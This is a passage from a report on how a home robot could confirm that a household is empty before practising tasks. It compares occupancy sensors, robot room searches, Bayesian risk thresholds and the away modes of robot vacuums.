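Philips Hue's MotionAware uses radio signals between lamps instead. Hackaday's *Smart Bulbs Are Turning Into Motion Sensors* (2025) reports that the lamps should be one to seven metres apart, and that they may detect movement in nearby rooms or on another floor. In a block of flats, a neighbour's movement could therefore keep the robot idle. Notebookcheck reports that MotionAware's founder has only hinted at a later update that would recognise a person who stays still.

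A new standard should make it easier to build Wi-Fi sensing into ordinary equipment. IEEE, the engineering body responsible for the Wi-Fi standards, published 802.11bf on September 26, 2025. It changes how devices use the radio channel so that they can sense their surroundings at frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, list presence detection among the intended uses. The standard sets common rules for taking measurements, but software can still misinterpret the results. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) notes that even small furniture changes alter the signal paths. A robot that leaves a chair in a new place would therefore change the readings for the next session.

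### How the sensors compare

The table assumes ordinary installations. "Closed rooms" means rooms behind a shut door with no sensor of their own.

| Sensor | Detects a still person | Covers closed rooms | Counts people | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive infrared | Rarely | No | No | Seconds | Misses a reader; reacts to a pet |
| Door contact or lock | No | Only when the door opens | No | Immediate | Can't tell leaving from arriving |
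| Carbon dioxide | Yes, if air reaches it | Poorly | Roughly at best | Minutes or longer | Open window hides a person |
| Electricity meter | No | Yes, if somebody uses power | No | Minutes to an hour | Misses quiet residents |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Often, with suitable processing | Poorly | Some systems | Seconds | Misses a person lying behind furniture |
| Wi-Fi sensing | Unreliably | Partly | Not in the products above | Seconds | Misses people away from the links |
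| Device activity | Rarely | Only if a device is there | No | Immediate when used | Treats silence as absence |

### The person asleep upstairs

A sleeping person is the hardest to detect because several kinds of sensor all rely on activity. Someone who worked a night shift and is asleep at eleven in the morning opens no doors, uses no appliances and gives no voice commands. Using a motion sensor as well as an electricity meter helps little, since both depend on the person getting up. Breathing is the most useful sign left, but a CO₂ sensor or radar in the living room won't reliably detect it behind a bedroom door.

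Electricity monitoring can also mistake a sleeping resident for an empty home. Chen and colleagues estimate an empty home's electricity use from the small hours, when residents are usually in bed. Someone who sleeps through the day therefore produces almost exactly the pattern that the algorithm treats as absence. They don't try to detect people at night, and instead assume that anyone who was at home in the evening has stayed.

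Researchers also often study whether a single room is empty. Khamaisi and Rodrigues counted their living room as vacant from midnight to seven. That is reasonable for one room, but a robot that treated the whole home as vacant during those hours would practise while the family slept.

Much of this research aims to save energy, and a thermostat can tolerate mistakes about whether anyone is home. If it turns down the heating while somebody naps, the room cools slowly and the person can turn the heating back up. Batra and colleagues count missed presence as discomfort and mistaken presence as wasted energy. Farjadnia and colleagues tuned their models with a score that balances the two kinds of error. A practising robot needs a very different balance, because it could injure somebody whose presence was missed.

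Developers can set detectors to report a person on weaker evidence, which leads to fewer missed people but more false alarms. In home A, Chen and colleagues lowered the summer thresholds from the night's maximum values to its averages, and accuracy rose from 79% to 90%. More cautious settings won't always improve accuracy, but a robot maker should accept them even when the robot loses many hours of practice. These settings still can't detect a person who leaves no trace in the data, so bedrooms need sensors that respond to breathing, or the robot needs another way to confirm that the rooms are empty.

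### When the robot sets off the sensors

A practising robot can trigger the sensors meant to detect people. Suppose the system switches to "away" after 15 minutes without motion. The robot starts work, crosses the kitchen and triggers the PIR sensor, so the system switches back to "home" and the robot stops. Fifteen minutes later, the cycle repeats. If the burglar alarm is armed, the robot's first crossing may also set off the siren.

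Robot vacuums can set off home motion sensors. In *Roomba Triggering SmartThings Motion Sensor*, a user complains that a daily cleaning run triggers the motion sensor every time, and the alarm too if it is armed. SimpliSafe attributes such triggers to the vacuum's heat. Amazon's home robot Astro can also set off motion detectors from Ring, another Amazon brand, and Amazon has a help page on preventing this.

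One way to keep a robot vacuum from triggering a motion sensor is to mount the sensor upside down about 1.2 metres above the floor, so that it detects people but misses everything lower down. This won't work for a humanoid loading plates at counter height. The vacuum maker AEG recommends using an alarm's "pet" mode, which has a similar limitation with a large robot.

Other owners change the alarm setting. One SimpliSafe customer sets it to "Home" whenever the vacuum runs. In *Will a Robot vacuum cleaner trigger the alarm?*, on an alarm retailer's forum, one person replies that the only sure solution is to disarm the motion sensors and arm only the doors and windows. That prevents false alarms, but a burglar who is already inside can then move around undetected. If the robot treats the "Home" setting as evidence that someone is home, it will not practise.

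Amazon recommends keeping Astro's dock and route at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the detectors, using zones that the robot may not enter. Keeping that distance from every detector would rule out practice in many kitchens. As a last resort, owners can lower a detector's sensitivity, but Amazon warns that, at least in business premises, the lowest setting may miss people and take longer to respond.

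A more selective remedy is to mask only the sensors along the robot's known path. The system compares each motion report with the robot's log of where it was, and ignores reports that the robot's own movement could explain. However, this makes the system least able to detect people close to the robot, where they are in most danger. For example, if a robot fetches plates from the hall and practises in the kitchen, the system masks the sensors in both, so a resident can walk from the front door to the dishwasher without triggering any active motion sensor.

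Short pauses could recover some of that coverage. If the robot stands still for 30 seconds in every five minutes, any motion in the masked rooms during the pause must have another cause. The pauses would use a tenth of the practice time, and somebody could still walk in during the four and a half minutes between them, so the robot's own cameras would have to watch the room during that time.

Masking matters less for sensors that the robot doesn't trigger. A robot doesn't breathe, so a rise in CO₂ still suggests a person. Its charger raises the home's electricity use, but the system can measure and subtract that amount. The front-door contact needs no masking, because a robot practising with plates doesn't need to open the door. If the door opens during practice, the robot should assume somebody is coming in.

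## Confirming that the home is empty before starting

A robot can look for people in places that fixed sensors miss. Before practising, it could tour the rooms, call out, and wait for an answer. Roboticists have already built most of what this requires, usually so that robots can find someone and deliver a reminder or a video call. Those robots can stop at the first person they find, but confirming that a home is empty requires checking everywhere.

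### Touring the rooms

*Finding People in Apartments with a Mobile Robot* (Volkhardt and Gross, 2013) describes a typical search. The robot has a list of viewpoints, such as beside the couch or in the kitchen, and drives to the nearest one it hasn't visited. On the way, it looks for legs in the laser scan and for faces and body shapes in the camera image. When something resembles a person, the robot stops, turns towards it and checks again with a slower detector, which takes four to five seconds per image but can recognise people who are sitting or partly hidden. Standing still also lets the robot detect small movements, such as a turning head.

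If the second look confirms a person, the robot drives up and waits for someone to touch its screen. If nobody does, the robot marks the spot as a false detection and ignores a two-metre-wide area around it for the rest of the search. That works for delivering reminders, but it would be dangerous before practice, because somebody asleep on the sofa won't touch the screen. Before practising, a robot should treat anything resembling a person as a person until a better look rules it out.

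A depth camera can reveal the shape of a body in a dim room because it measures the distance to each point in view. A thermal camera detects warm skin in the dark, and microphones can pick up snoring or a running shower through a door. But a thick duvet hides both shape and heat, and the robot's motors can drown out quiet breathing, so the robot has to stop to listen.

Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Home Safety through Multisensory Robotic Detection of Fallen Persons*, gave a robot vacuum a voice assistant and used the vacuum's camera to look for older people lying on the floor. At each search point, the vacuum turns in seven steps and takes pictures. A neural network scores each picture for signs of a person lying down. After one high score or two somewhat lower ones, the robot speaks to the person. If they ask for help or don't answer, the system alerts an emergency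 service and sends a picture.

A practising robot could also announce in every room that it is about to start, and cancel the session if anyone answers. Silence is much weaker evidence than an answer, because someone at home may be asleep, wearing headphones, hard of hearing or a toddler. If the robot has detected someone who doesn't respond, it should treat the silence as a possible emergency, as Feilacher and colleagues' vacuum does. Calling out may wake a night-shift worker, but so would an accident during practice, such as breaking a plate.

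Someone may be home during the tour, so the robot should move slowly, with empty hands and its arms close to its body.

### How often robots find people

Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, in *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, tested companion robots in 2018 in the flats of 20 people aged 62 to 94 who lived alone in Erfurt, Germany. Of the 798 searches they analysed from 16 of these tests, 620 (78%) succeeded. Some searches failed because furniture, such as the back of an armchair, hid the resident, and others because the resident had gone out without the home's sensors registering it. A search also counted as failed if the resident didn't touch the robot to confirm that it had found them. The 22% failure rate therefore overstates how often the robot missed somebody who was there. But the robot searched mainly when it had a reminder or an activity to offer, so the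 result shows little about how well it finds people asleep in bed.

Tests in empty homes are rarer. In *Playing Hide and Seek with a Mobile Companion Robot* (2011), Volkhardt, Mueller and colleagues had a robot search a three-room flat of 60 square metres. The robot compared the colours at seven known resting places with stored colours of the empty seats and of the person's clothes. It also used general person detectors and hints from motion sensors. The flat was empty in 18 games, and in 15 of them the robot reported a person who wasn't there.

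The researchers calculate that if the robot judges each place correctly 80% of the time, it judges all seven correctly only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). To have a 99% chance of checking seven empty places without a false detection, it would have to be right about 99.86% of the time at each, or wrong only about once in 700 looks.

Volkhardt and Gross later added a second look, which reduces false detections. It raised the success rate from 72% to 91% in 54 searches with each method. Without it, the robot drove up to many things that weren't people and sometimes hit obstacles on the way.

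| Test | Situation | Searches | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkhardt and colleagues | Person mostly lounging | 73 | 74% | 28 seconds |
| Same study | Person standing | 15 | 87% | 32 seconds |
| Same study | Nobody in the flat | 18 | 17% | 25 seconds |
| Volkhardt and Gross | Person sitting or standing, with second look | 54 | 91% | 56 seconds |
| Gross and colleagues | Residents in their own flats | 798 | 78% | 22 seconds |

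The last two times are only for searches that found someone, and a search that finds nobody should take longer. Volkhardt and Gross's robot needed 80 seconds just to drive to every viewpoint in three rooms and a hallway, without stopping to check anything. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) describes a system that found people in 94% of 198 runs, none of them in a home, but each failed search took more than 200 seconds. Spending a few minutes on a search is still worthwhile if the robot can then practise for an hour.

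Clutter can still make a robot detect a person who isn't there. In the simulated house and office of *SOCRATES* (2023), longer searches led to more false detections because the scenes were crowded and contained overlapping clothes. Feilacher and colleagues' network scored a pile of clothing 0.91 as a person lying down, close to the 0.94 it gave a real person lying down. Even so, their complete system caused only one false alarm in six months in private flats, which suggests that detection has improved greatly since 2011.

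Their network recognised 86% of the people lying down in its test pictures. If its misses were independent, it would miss the same person in two consecutive pictures only about 2% of the time. But a sofa that hides a person in one picture may well hide them in the next, so extra pictures help only if the robot takes them from different positions.

A robot can't conclude that a home is empty just because it hasn't detected anyone during its ordinary day. In *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, Lee, Atrash and colleagues gave Amazon's Astro new software for finding people. In five employees' homes, it detected people for only 7–25% of the time that the participants said they were at home. An earlier version had searched from room to room until it found somebody, but users found this disruptive. The team therefore limited each search to three rooms,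 though homes in the study had between three and ten. To confirm that nobody is in, a robot would have to check every room, which would disturb no one if the home is empty.

Researchers have mostly measured how well robots find people. *MLLM-Search* (2024), which uses AI models that handle both images and text, scores a robot on how often it finds the person, how direct its route is and how long it takes. For a practising robot, the most important measure would be how often it declares an occupied home empty. Test homes should include people in bed, behind closed doors and on the floor.

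### Closed doors, beds, bathrooms and pets

The robot may learn almost nothing from its tour about a room with a closed door. Most wheeled robots can't open doors, and even if a humanoid can, many residents won't want it walking in on a sleeping guest. Households could routinely leave inside doors open when everyone goes out. An unexpectedly closed door would then be a warning that someone may be home, and the robot should not practise until somebody explains why the door is closed.

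A person in bed is hard to detect even with the bedroom door open. The duvet hides their legs and perhaps their face, and if they are asleep they may not move during the second look. A made bed would be easier to check, but few people will make theirs for that reason. A radar that detects breathing would be more dependable here than the robot's camera.

Privacy settings can also cause the robot to miss people. Volkhardt and Gross let residents mark areas, such as the bathroom, where the software discards any detection. This protects someone in the bath from being tracked, but a robot checking for people must record a marked room as unchecked, not empty. It could stop outside, listen for water and call through the door. Someone who has collapsed inside may not answer, so the bathroom also needs a sensor without a camera.

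A dog may follow the robot from room to room and cause repeated false detections. A filter that ignores pets can also miss a small child, so it would be safer for the robot to recognise the household's own animals and treat any other warm, moving thing as a person. Residents could shut the dog in a bedroom before they leave, but then the robot would have another closed room to check.

### Combining the evidence

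No single check is good enough, so the robot has to combine several. *Active Localization of People with a Mobile Robot*, by Bennewitz, Pastrana and Burgard, describes a robot that maintained probabilities for where people were and used them to choose where to look next. To decide whether to practise, the home robot needs only one probability, *p*, the chance that anybody is in.

By Bayes' rule, after a piece of evidence E,

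P(in | E) = P(E | in) × P(in) / P(E)

and P(empty | E) has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

P(in | E) / P(empty | E) = [P(in) / P(empty)] × [P(E | in) / P(E | empty)]

The left side is the odds that somebody is home. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probability in an occupied home to its probability in an empty one.

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Every registered phone is out, but there is still a 10% chance that somebody is in, which gives odds of 1/9. The motion sensors have detected nothing for 30 minutes. This has a probability of 0.2 if somebody is in and 0.98 if the home is empty. The robot then tours the rooms and finds nobody, which has a probability of 0.05 if somebody is in and 0.99 if the home is empty. The odds become

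1/9 × 0.2/0.98 × 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.00115

and the chance that somebody is in is about 0.11%.

That calculation assumes that the tour's 5% miss rate also applies to people whom the motion sensors have already missed. It probably doesn't. A manufacturer might measure 5% with volunteers sitting and standing in open rooms, whereas a person who has triggered no motion sensor for half an hour is quite likely to be in bed. Suppose that in about half of such cases the sleeper is behind a closed door, so the tour misses them with a probability of 0.5. Then

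1/9 × 0.2/0.98 × 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.0115

and the chance is about 1.1%, ten times higher, although the robot has seen exactly the same thing. An engineer who tested each sensor separately and multiplied the results would not notice the difference. The tour has to be tested with people whom the other sensors have missed.

If the bedroom door is still shut when the robot tours the home again, the second tour adds almost no evidence, and multiplying by 0.05/0.99 again would understate the chance that someone is home.

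### How sure the robot has to be

Let B be the benefit of a practice session in an empty home, and C the average harm of running it when somebody is present. C is an average because many such sessions would hurt nobody. If the robot practises, the expected gain is

(1 − p) × B − p × C

and if it stays on its dock, the gain is zero. Practising is worthwhile only if the expression is positive, which gives

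p < B / (B + C)

If C is 200 times B, the limit is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The robot may start when the chance that somebody is home is 0.11%, but not when a closed door raises it to 1.1%.

The table shows how much the decision depends on the tour. The 22% row uses the failure rate from Gross and colleagues' searches, which is probably too high for people who are awake and too low for people asleep behind a door.

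| Tour | Chance that somebody is in | Practice is worthwhile if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% of people | 0.11% | 873 × B |
| Misses 22% | 0.51% | 196 × B |
| Misses 50% | 1.1% | 87 × B |
| No tour | 2.2% | 44 × B |

At a miss rate of 22%, the robot narrowly fails the 0.5% test. Because these numbers are so uncertain, a manufacturer should leave a wide margin.

C is the most uncertain number. A session might make a robot slightly better at loading plates, and it is hard to say how many such sessions would justify a small risk of injuring a child. If C were 1,000 times B, the limit would be about 0.1%, and even the most favourable row would fail. Even a limit of 0.5% would allow a robot that practised 200 times a year to do so with somebody in the home about once a year.

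The rule is still useful because it shows what a manufacturer can change. Suppose the robot folds towels slowly instead of handling plates, which halves the benefit but cuts the harm to a twentieth. C is then 20 times B, and the limit rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. In this example, the robot could fold towels without doing the tour first, even with the bedroom door closed. Making practice gentler can do more than adding another sensor, and it also protects people whom every sensor has missed.

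A robot could use a different confidence threshold for each kind of practice. If its confidence that the home is empty is too low for practising with plates, it could still practise with towels.

### Asking the residents

The simplest check is to ask whoever leaves last. The robot's app or a button by the door could let them confirm that nobody is home. They will often know about someone a phone or motion sensor would miss, such as a friend asleep in the spare room.

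Suppose residents tap the button by mistake on 2% of days when somebody is home, and remember to tap it on 90% of days when the home is empty. A tap then multiplies the odds that somebody is home by 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. Without sensors or a tour, it would reduce the initial 10% chance to about 0.25%. Combined with the evidence in the closed-door example, it would reduce the chance from 1.1% to about 0.03%, if the resident's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's.

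The resident's tap is useful because the resident may know things the detection system doesn't, but it loses that advantage if people tap out of habit. A resident may also not know that a teenager came home at three in the morning. A specific question such as "Is anyone still asleep or visiting?" may prompt more thought than a general request to confirm. Residents shouldn't be able to automate the answer.

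A notification with a veto takes less effort. The robot tells every resident that practice will start in ten minutes unless somebody objects, and a parent at work can reply that one of the children is off school. But the robot treats silence as permission, even though a sleeping resident won't see the message and a guest won't receive it. If nobody objects on 60% of the days when somebody is in and on 97% of the days when the home is empty, the closed-door estimate falls only from 1.1% to about 0.7%, still above the limit for plates. Because residents can't object to a message they never received, the robot should also confirm that it reached their phones.

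A waiting period doesn't require anyone to respond. It catches residents who come back for their keys and gives late phone reports time to arrive. It does little to detect people who are asleep, since someone who usually sleeps until two in the afternoon could go undetected all morning. If 80% of people who go undetected by the motion sensors for one half-hour also go undetected for the next, a second half-hour without motion lowers the estimated probability that someone is home only from 1.1% to about 0.9%.

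Before practising with plates or doing other forceful tasks, the robot should require both a tap from the resident confirming that the home is empty and a complete tour of the home. A waiting period and a chance to veto may be enough for slow work with towels. Any tap should expire the next time the front door opens, because it doesn't account for anyone who comes in then.

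## How robot vacuums already clean while people are out

Robot vacuums start on much weaker evidence that residents are out than a practising robot would need. Typically, a vacuum starts when a resident's phone leaves a set area around the home or a door locks, without searching the home for people. Owners accept this because a vacuum that starts at the wrong moment is usually just a nuisance.

### From timetables to departures

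In the simplest arrangement, the owner picks a time, some rooms and a cleaning mode, and the robot repeats the job on that schedule whether or not anyone is home. Roborock, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, promotes such routines in its app. They suit a household that leaves at the same time every morning, but work less well on days when someone stays home.

iRobot (2020), the American company that launched the Roomba vacuum in 2002, announced an alternative in August 2020. With what it called event-based automations, a Roomba could start cleaning when Life360, a location-sharing app, showed that its owner had left, or when the owner locked an August smart lock. It could also stop when the owner returned. The connections ran through IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that links devices and apps from different companies.

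The Life360 connection lasted less than eleven weeks. According to iRobot's support page *IFTTT Integrations Partners and Automation Experiences*, the company stopped supporting it on November 6, 2020, and disabled the schedules owners had built on it. Locks and thermostats still worked as triggers, but according to iRobot's release notes, the app could not use the phone's own location until February 2021. By September, when it launched the Roomba j7+, iRobot was marketing this location feature as "Clean While I'm Away" (iRobot, 2021). The owner draws a boundary around the home, and the robot starts when the phone leaves it and stops when the phone returns.

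### Why iRobot wanted people out of the way

iRobot's motive was to avoid annoying people. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, said that users turned their Roombas off about a third of the time because the interruptions frustrated them, Make Tech Easier reported in 2020. The figure is second-hand, with no account of how iRobot measured it, and Angle was promoting the remedy.

In an interview for VentureBeat's *iRobot's Genius platform marks shift from autonomy to human-robot collaboration* (2020), Angle argued that a person shutting the robot off is worse than the robot getting stuck, because the person had to be annoyed enough to do it. He had once thought the perfect robot was one nobody had to touch, but found that customers wanted to control when, where and how it cleaned.

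In TechRadar's *The new Roomba J7+ fixes one of the biggest issues*, Carrie-Ann Skinner describes a robot vacuum that interrupted television and Zoom meetings. Skinner had to keep out of its way when going to make tea, and felt like an intruder at home.

Angle also described software that suggests rules based on the other devices in a home. He told VentureBeat that if an alarm is turned off between 9:30 a.m. and 3 p.m., probably nobody is home, because "people aren't sleeping". But someone who works nights may be asleep then. A vacuum that starts cleaning could wake them, though they can press the button to stop it.

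### One phone or all of them

Google's presence rule, described earlier, waits for the last registered phone to leave, but robots from several vacuum makers can start before then. According to iRobot, if several phones are logged in to the same account, the robot can start when any one of them leaves the area. If one partner leaves at eight and the other at nine, the Roomba can clean for an hour while the second partner is still home.

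By default, the robot starts the first time the owner leaves, according to iRobot's scheduling instructions. Someone who walks the dog at half past six could set it off while the rest of the family is asleep. The owner can prevent this by setting a time window, and can also choose which days the rule applies or turn the rule off temporarily.

iRobot's other triggers have similar gaps. An August lock can start the robot when the door locks or unlocks, but people also lock the door when they go to bed. A garage door can start it by opening or closing, which doesn't show whether the car was leaving. An ecobee thermostat provides better evidence, because it can start the robot when it senses that people are away.

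Tapo, TP-Link's smart-home brand, also treats each phone separately. According to its geofencing FAQ, any phone with the rule enabled can trigger it by leaving or arriving. The radius can be from 100 metres to 2 kilometres. Tapo says it uses only GPS, whereas Google's Home app can combine GPS with mobile and Wi-Fi signals. If the app loses its internet connection, the rule stops working, so a resident who comes home with no mobile data may find the vacuum still running.

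A Tapo owner can add conditions on when the vacuum runs. TP-Link's *Automating Your Robot Vacuum with Schedules and Smart Actions* suggests using a door sensor to keep it from running while the nursery door is closed. Because the household already closes that door when the baby is asleep, the rule works without detecting the baby. TP-Link also offers "Ask Before Cleaning", which sends the owner a notification to confirm a scheduled clean before it starts.

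Wyze, an American maker of inexpensive smart-home devices, also offers a location trigger. In a 2022 thread on its forum, *Automatically start vacuuming when I leave home (via Wyze app or IFTTT)*, a customer asks for this feature and learns that the app's rules already include it.

IFTTT's *Start iRobot when everyone leaves home* rule uses group location to start a Roomba when the last member of a group leaves the area. Each member has to install the IFTTT app and share their location, so the rule doesn't account for guests and small children.

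Samsung's SmartThings, a system for controlling devices from many makers, can also start a Roomba through IFTTT. The IFTTT rule *Start iRobot cleaning when SmartThings detects no presence* starts the robot when one named device is no longer present. If that device is one resident's phone, the robot can start while everybody else is still home, even though the rule's introduction describes it as starting the robot when nobody is detected at home.

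Home Assistant is free software that people run themselves to automate their homes. Its *Start cleaning* suggests starting a vacuum once the house is empty, but the owner has to decide what counts as empty. Home Assistant also works with vacuums whose own apps offer less, including Roborock's.

### Continue, pause or dock

Starting and stopping are separate commands, and in many set-ups the owner has to create a rule for each. If the owner creates only the starting rule, the vacuum keeps cleaning when somebody comes home.

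iRobot gives owners several choices. In the 2021 version, the robot stops when the phone returns, and TechRadar adds that it goes back to its charging base. In July 2021, iRobot added "Pause & Notify", which halts the robot when the owner comes home and lets them decide what it should do next. That suits somebody who has only come back for an umbrella and would like the floor finished.

A vacuum that pauses when somebody comes home may be left in the middle of the hall. One that returns to its dock eventually gets out of the way, but it keeps driving through the home as the person walks in. Both drawbacks are tolerable with a low, light machine that people can see and step over.

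The same command can also have different effects on different vacuums. In *Snoozable Vacuum Schedule with Notification Control*, Home Assistant user travipross shares a script that sends "stop" instead of "pause", because some vacuums can't pause and return to their docks when they receive a "pause" command.

The table shows what each set-up does. "Continues" means that the vacuum keeps cleaning unless the owner intervenes or has added another rule.

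| Set-up | What starts it | Who has to leave | When somebody returns | What the owner can limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Roombas, classic app | Timetable, phone, lock, thermostat or garage door | Any one logged-in phone, if phones are the trigger | Stops, docks, or pauses and notifies, depending on settings | Time window, days, rooms |
| Newer Roombas, new app | Timetable | Nobody | Continues | Times, rooms, keep-out zones |
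| Tapo | Timetable or phone | Any one enabled phone | Continues, or docks if the owner adds a rule | Radius, delay, door conditions |
| Wyze | Timetable or phone | The phone that triggers the rule | Continues, or stops or docks if the owner adds a rule | Depends on the rule |
| Roborock's own app | Timetable | Nobody | Continues | Times, rooms, cleaning mode |
| Roomba with IFTTT group location | Phones | Every member of the group | Continues, or docks if the owner adds a rule | Area and group members |
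| Roomba with SmartThings through IFTTT | A device's absence | One named device | Continues, or docks if the owner adds a rule | Which device counts |
| Home Assistant | Whatever the owner chooses | Whoever the owner's rule covers | Pauses, stops or docks, if the owner adds a rule | Almost anything the owner can program |

### What remains after iRobot's sale

iRobot entered bankruptcy proceedings in December 2025. On January 23, 2026, iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, the Chinese company that had been building most of its robots under contract, now owned all of it. iRobot and Picea said that customer service and app updates would continue as before, according to Keller, in *New owner strengthens iRobot*.

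The leave-home feature is still on the support pages for the classic app, which iRobot keeps for older models. iRobot's release notes list two updates to that app between the sale and June 2026, and both contain only fixes and stability improvements.

Roombas in the series sold since March 2025 use a different app. It launched with time-based scheduling, and iRobot's *Roomba® Home App Software Release Notes* mention no leave-home trigger in any version up to July 2026, though they may not list every feature. Some of these robots can connect to Apple Home, according to GB News' *Roomba launches major update to robot vacuums*, and owners may be able to set up a leave-home rule there. Still, someone who replaces an old Roomba with a new one may lose a feature that iRobot once advertised as a reason to buy.

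### Delays in linked services

Linking services adds a delay on top of the phone's own. Some IFTTT triggers, including the SmartThings one, work in real time, which means the other service notifies IFTTT of an event and the rule normally runs within a few seconds. For the group location trigger, IFTTT instead checks for new events every hour on the free plan, every 15 minutes on Starter, and every 5 minutes on Pro and Pro+.

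If a resident comes home at a time unrelated to the checks and the phone reports the arrival immediately, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be any length up to the full interval, so it averages half the interval.

| Time between checks | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of a check within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.7% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.7% |
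| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20% |

IFTTT labels the group-location triggers as Pro features, so the last row probably applies, though the same page also lists the slower intervals. IFTTT's *Dock your iRobot when any group member arrives home* has the same intervals. Even with checks every five minutes, four out of five arriving residents would be home for more than a minute before IFTTT sent the robot to its dock.

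Polling can also start a robot after somebody has come back. Suppose the last resident leaves at 9:01 and returns at 9:04. When IFTTT checks at 9:05, it finds the 9:01 departure and, unless something has cancelled that event, starts the vacuum while the resident is home.

A second rule that docks the robot on arrival may not help. If IFTTT processes the arrival before the departure, it sends the dock command to a robot that is already docked, and then the start command sends it out. A practising robot should therefore check who is home when it starts, even if it has just received a report that everyone left.

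### Coming home to a stuck robot or a mess

Vacuums fail while people are out, and several products have features to deal with this. IFTTT can retrieve a list of times when a Roomba got stuck. Home Assistant suggests, as an example of a useful automation, a notification when a Roborock vacuum gets stuck. Tapo has a trigger for when something goes wrong.

A notification that a robot vacuum is stuck helps only if somebody can act on it. An owner who gets one at work at ten can't free the vacuum until they get home at six. The floor stays dirty until then, but usually nothing gets worse.

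A vacuum that drives through pet mess can spread it across several rooms before anyone comes home. iRobot's j7+ uses a camera to recognise cords and pet waste and steer around them. In some countries, iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste in its first year. The company evidently thought that customers worried about this, and that the robot would avoid the waste often enough to make the promise affordable.

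The j7+ can also send its owner a photograph of an obstacle and ask whether to avoid it in future, so a person who is out can make a decision the robot would otherwise make alone. A practising robot could do something similar when a plate has slipped behind the dishwasher, provided it can wait safely for the answer.

These features show that makers expect such failures, but not how often owners come home to one or whether it discourages them from running the vacuum while they are out. Measuring that would require following households for months and recording both abandoned and completed jobs. iRobot had sold more than 30 million robots by 2020, but sales figures are no substitute for such a study because many owners may never have switched on an away feature.

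### How far the comparison holds

A robot vacuum uses a skill that its maker finished developing before selling it, while a practising robot is still learning. Spot, for example, initially failed almost half the time at clearing away toys, a failure rate few owners would accept in a vacuum.

The machines also do different kinds of damage. A vacuum stays on the floor and mostly pushes against things. A robot with arms can drop the objects it lifts, and NEO weighs 30 kilograms. A robot with arms that stops halfway through a job may be holding a plate over an open dishwasher, whereas a vacuum leaves part of the floor dirty.

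The previous section set the limit on the chance that somebody is home at B / (B + C). If vacuuming around a resident does as much harm (C), in annoyance, as a clean floor does good (B), the limit is 50%, and the vacuum can start whenever the chance is lower than that. If C is 200 times B, the illustrative figure used earlier for practice with plates, the limit is about 0.5%.

One phone leaving the home may be a good enough signal to start a vacuum. In a household of two, though, the other resident may still be there, so the signal is not nearly good enough for a robot practising with plates. Even if owners are happy with away modes on vacuums, the success of those modes is poor evidence that the same triggers would be safe for a practising robot.

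The way a vacuum learns from getting stuck doesn't transfer well to practising robots either. iRobot's 2020 software could learn where a Roomba had trouble and suggest a keep-out zone there. A practising robot has to keep trying things it finds difficult, such as an awkward rack, in order to improve. Its maker therefore needs another way to distinguish hazards from skills the robot should practise.

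The controls that vacuum makers give owners are more useful. Time windows, chosen days, room limits and a switch that suspends the arrangement would suit a practising robot. TP-Link's nursery-door condition would too, and it fits the earlier suggestion that an unexpectedly closed door should prevent practice. "Ask Before Cleaning" resembles the tap that confirms nobody is home, though the question would have to be about who is in the house. If the owner doesn't answer, the robot should stay on its dock.

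Since June 2021, the history in iRobot's app has shown what started each cleaning job. A practising robot needs the same record so that, if it moves while somebody is asleep upstairs, the household can find out whether a phone, a lock or a mistaken tap started it, and change the rule if necessary.

When the short-lived Life360 connection ended, some Roombas stopped cleaning automatically, which did no harm. But if a practising robot relied on an outside service to learn that somebody had come home, losing that service could leave it running with a person in the room. The robot can rely on outside services to start, because it stays on its dock if they fail, but whatever stops it should be inside the robot and the home.

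## Forecasting the absence and choosing what to practise

Once a robot has good evidence that nobody is home, it has to estimate how long the home will stay empty. If the estimate is ten minutes, the robot should stay on its dock, but four hours is long enough to get out some plates, make a couple of dozen practice attempts and put everything away.

Engineers have mostly forecast residents' returns in order to control heating, which has to come on before they arrive. A robot's practice scheduler should predict a return on weaker evidence than a thermostat would, because somebody may walk in on a session if the forecast is wrong.

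### Habits by weekday and hour

Residents are poor at predicting their own movements. In *Learning Time-Based Presence Probabilities*, Krumm and Brush (2011) asked 34 people in 11 households to mark on a weekly grid when they were usually at home, then had them carry GPS loggers for about eight weeks. When these people were away, their grids had them at home 68% of the time. The test mostly left out nights, when the loggers were charging and the grids were probably right, but this matters little here because a robot would practise in the daytime.

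Krumm and Brush then used the GPS records to calculate how likely each person was to be away in each of the week's 336 half-hours. They smoothed each probability towards its neighbours to fill gaps in the data, and added a component shared by all five weekdays. They also tested a rule that MIT researchers had proposed for thermostats. The rule predicts that a person will be home in 30 minutes whenever they are close enough to drive home in that time.

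| Forecast | Correct when the person was home | Correct when the person was away |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own weekly grid | 76% | 32% |
| Drive time, 30 minutes ahead | 100% | 10% |
| Weekly probabilities | 64% | 65% |
| Weekly probabilities and drive time, 30 minutes ahead | 66% | 68% |

The drive-time rule is nearly useless for saving energy, because it keeps the heating on almost all the time. But its errors are on the safe side for a robot, because to the nearest percent, it never predicted that somebody would be away when they were home. If a resident's phone is 40 minutes' drive away and its location is up to date, the resident can't get home for about 40 minutes.

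The rule seldom gives that much assurance. Krumm and Brush's participants spent most of their time close to home, so the rule could exclude a return within half an hour for only 10% of the time they were away, and a return within 90 minutes for only 6%. It also needs the phone's actual location, which some residents will not want to share, whereas a geofence reveals only which side of a boundary the phone is on.

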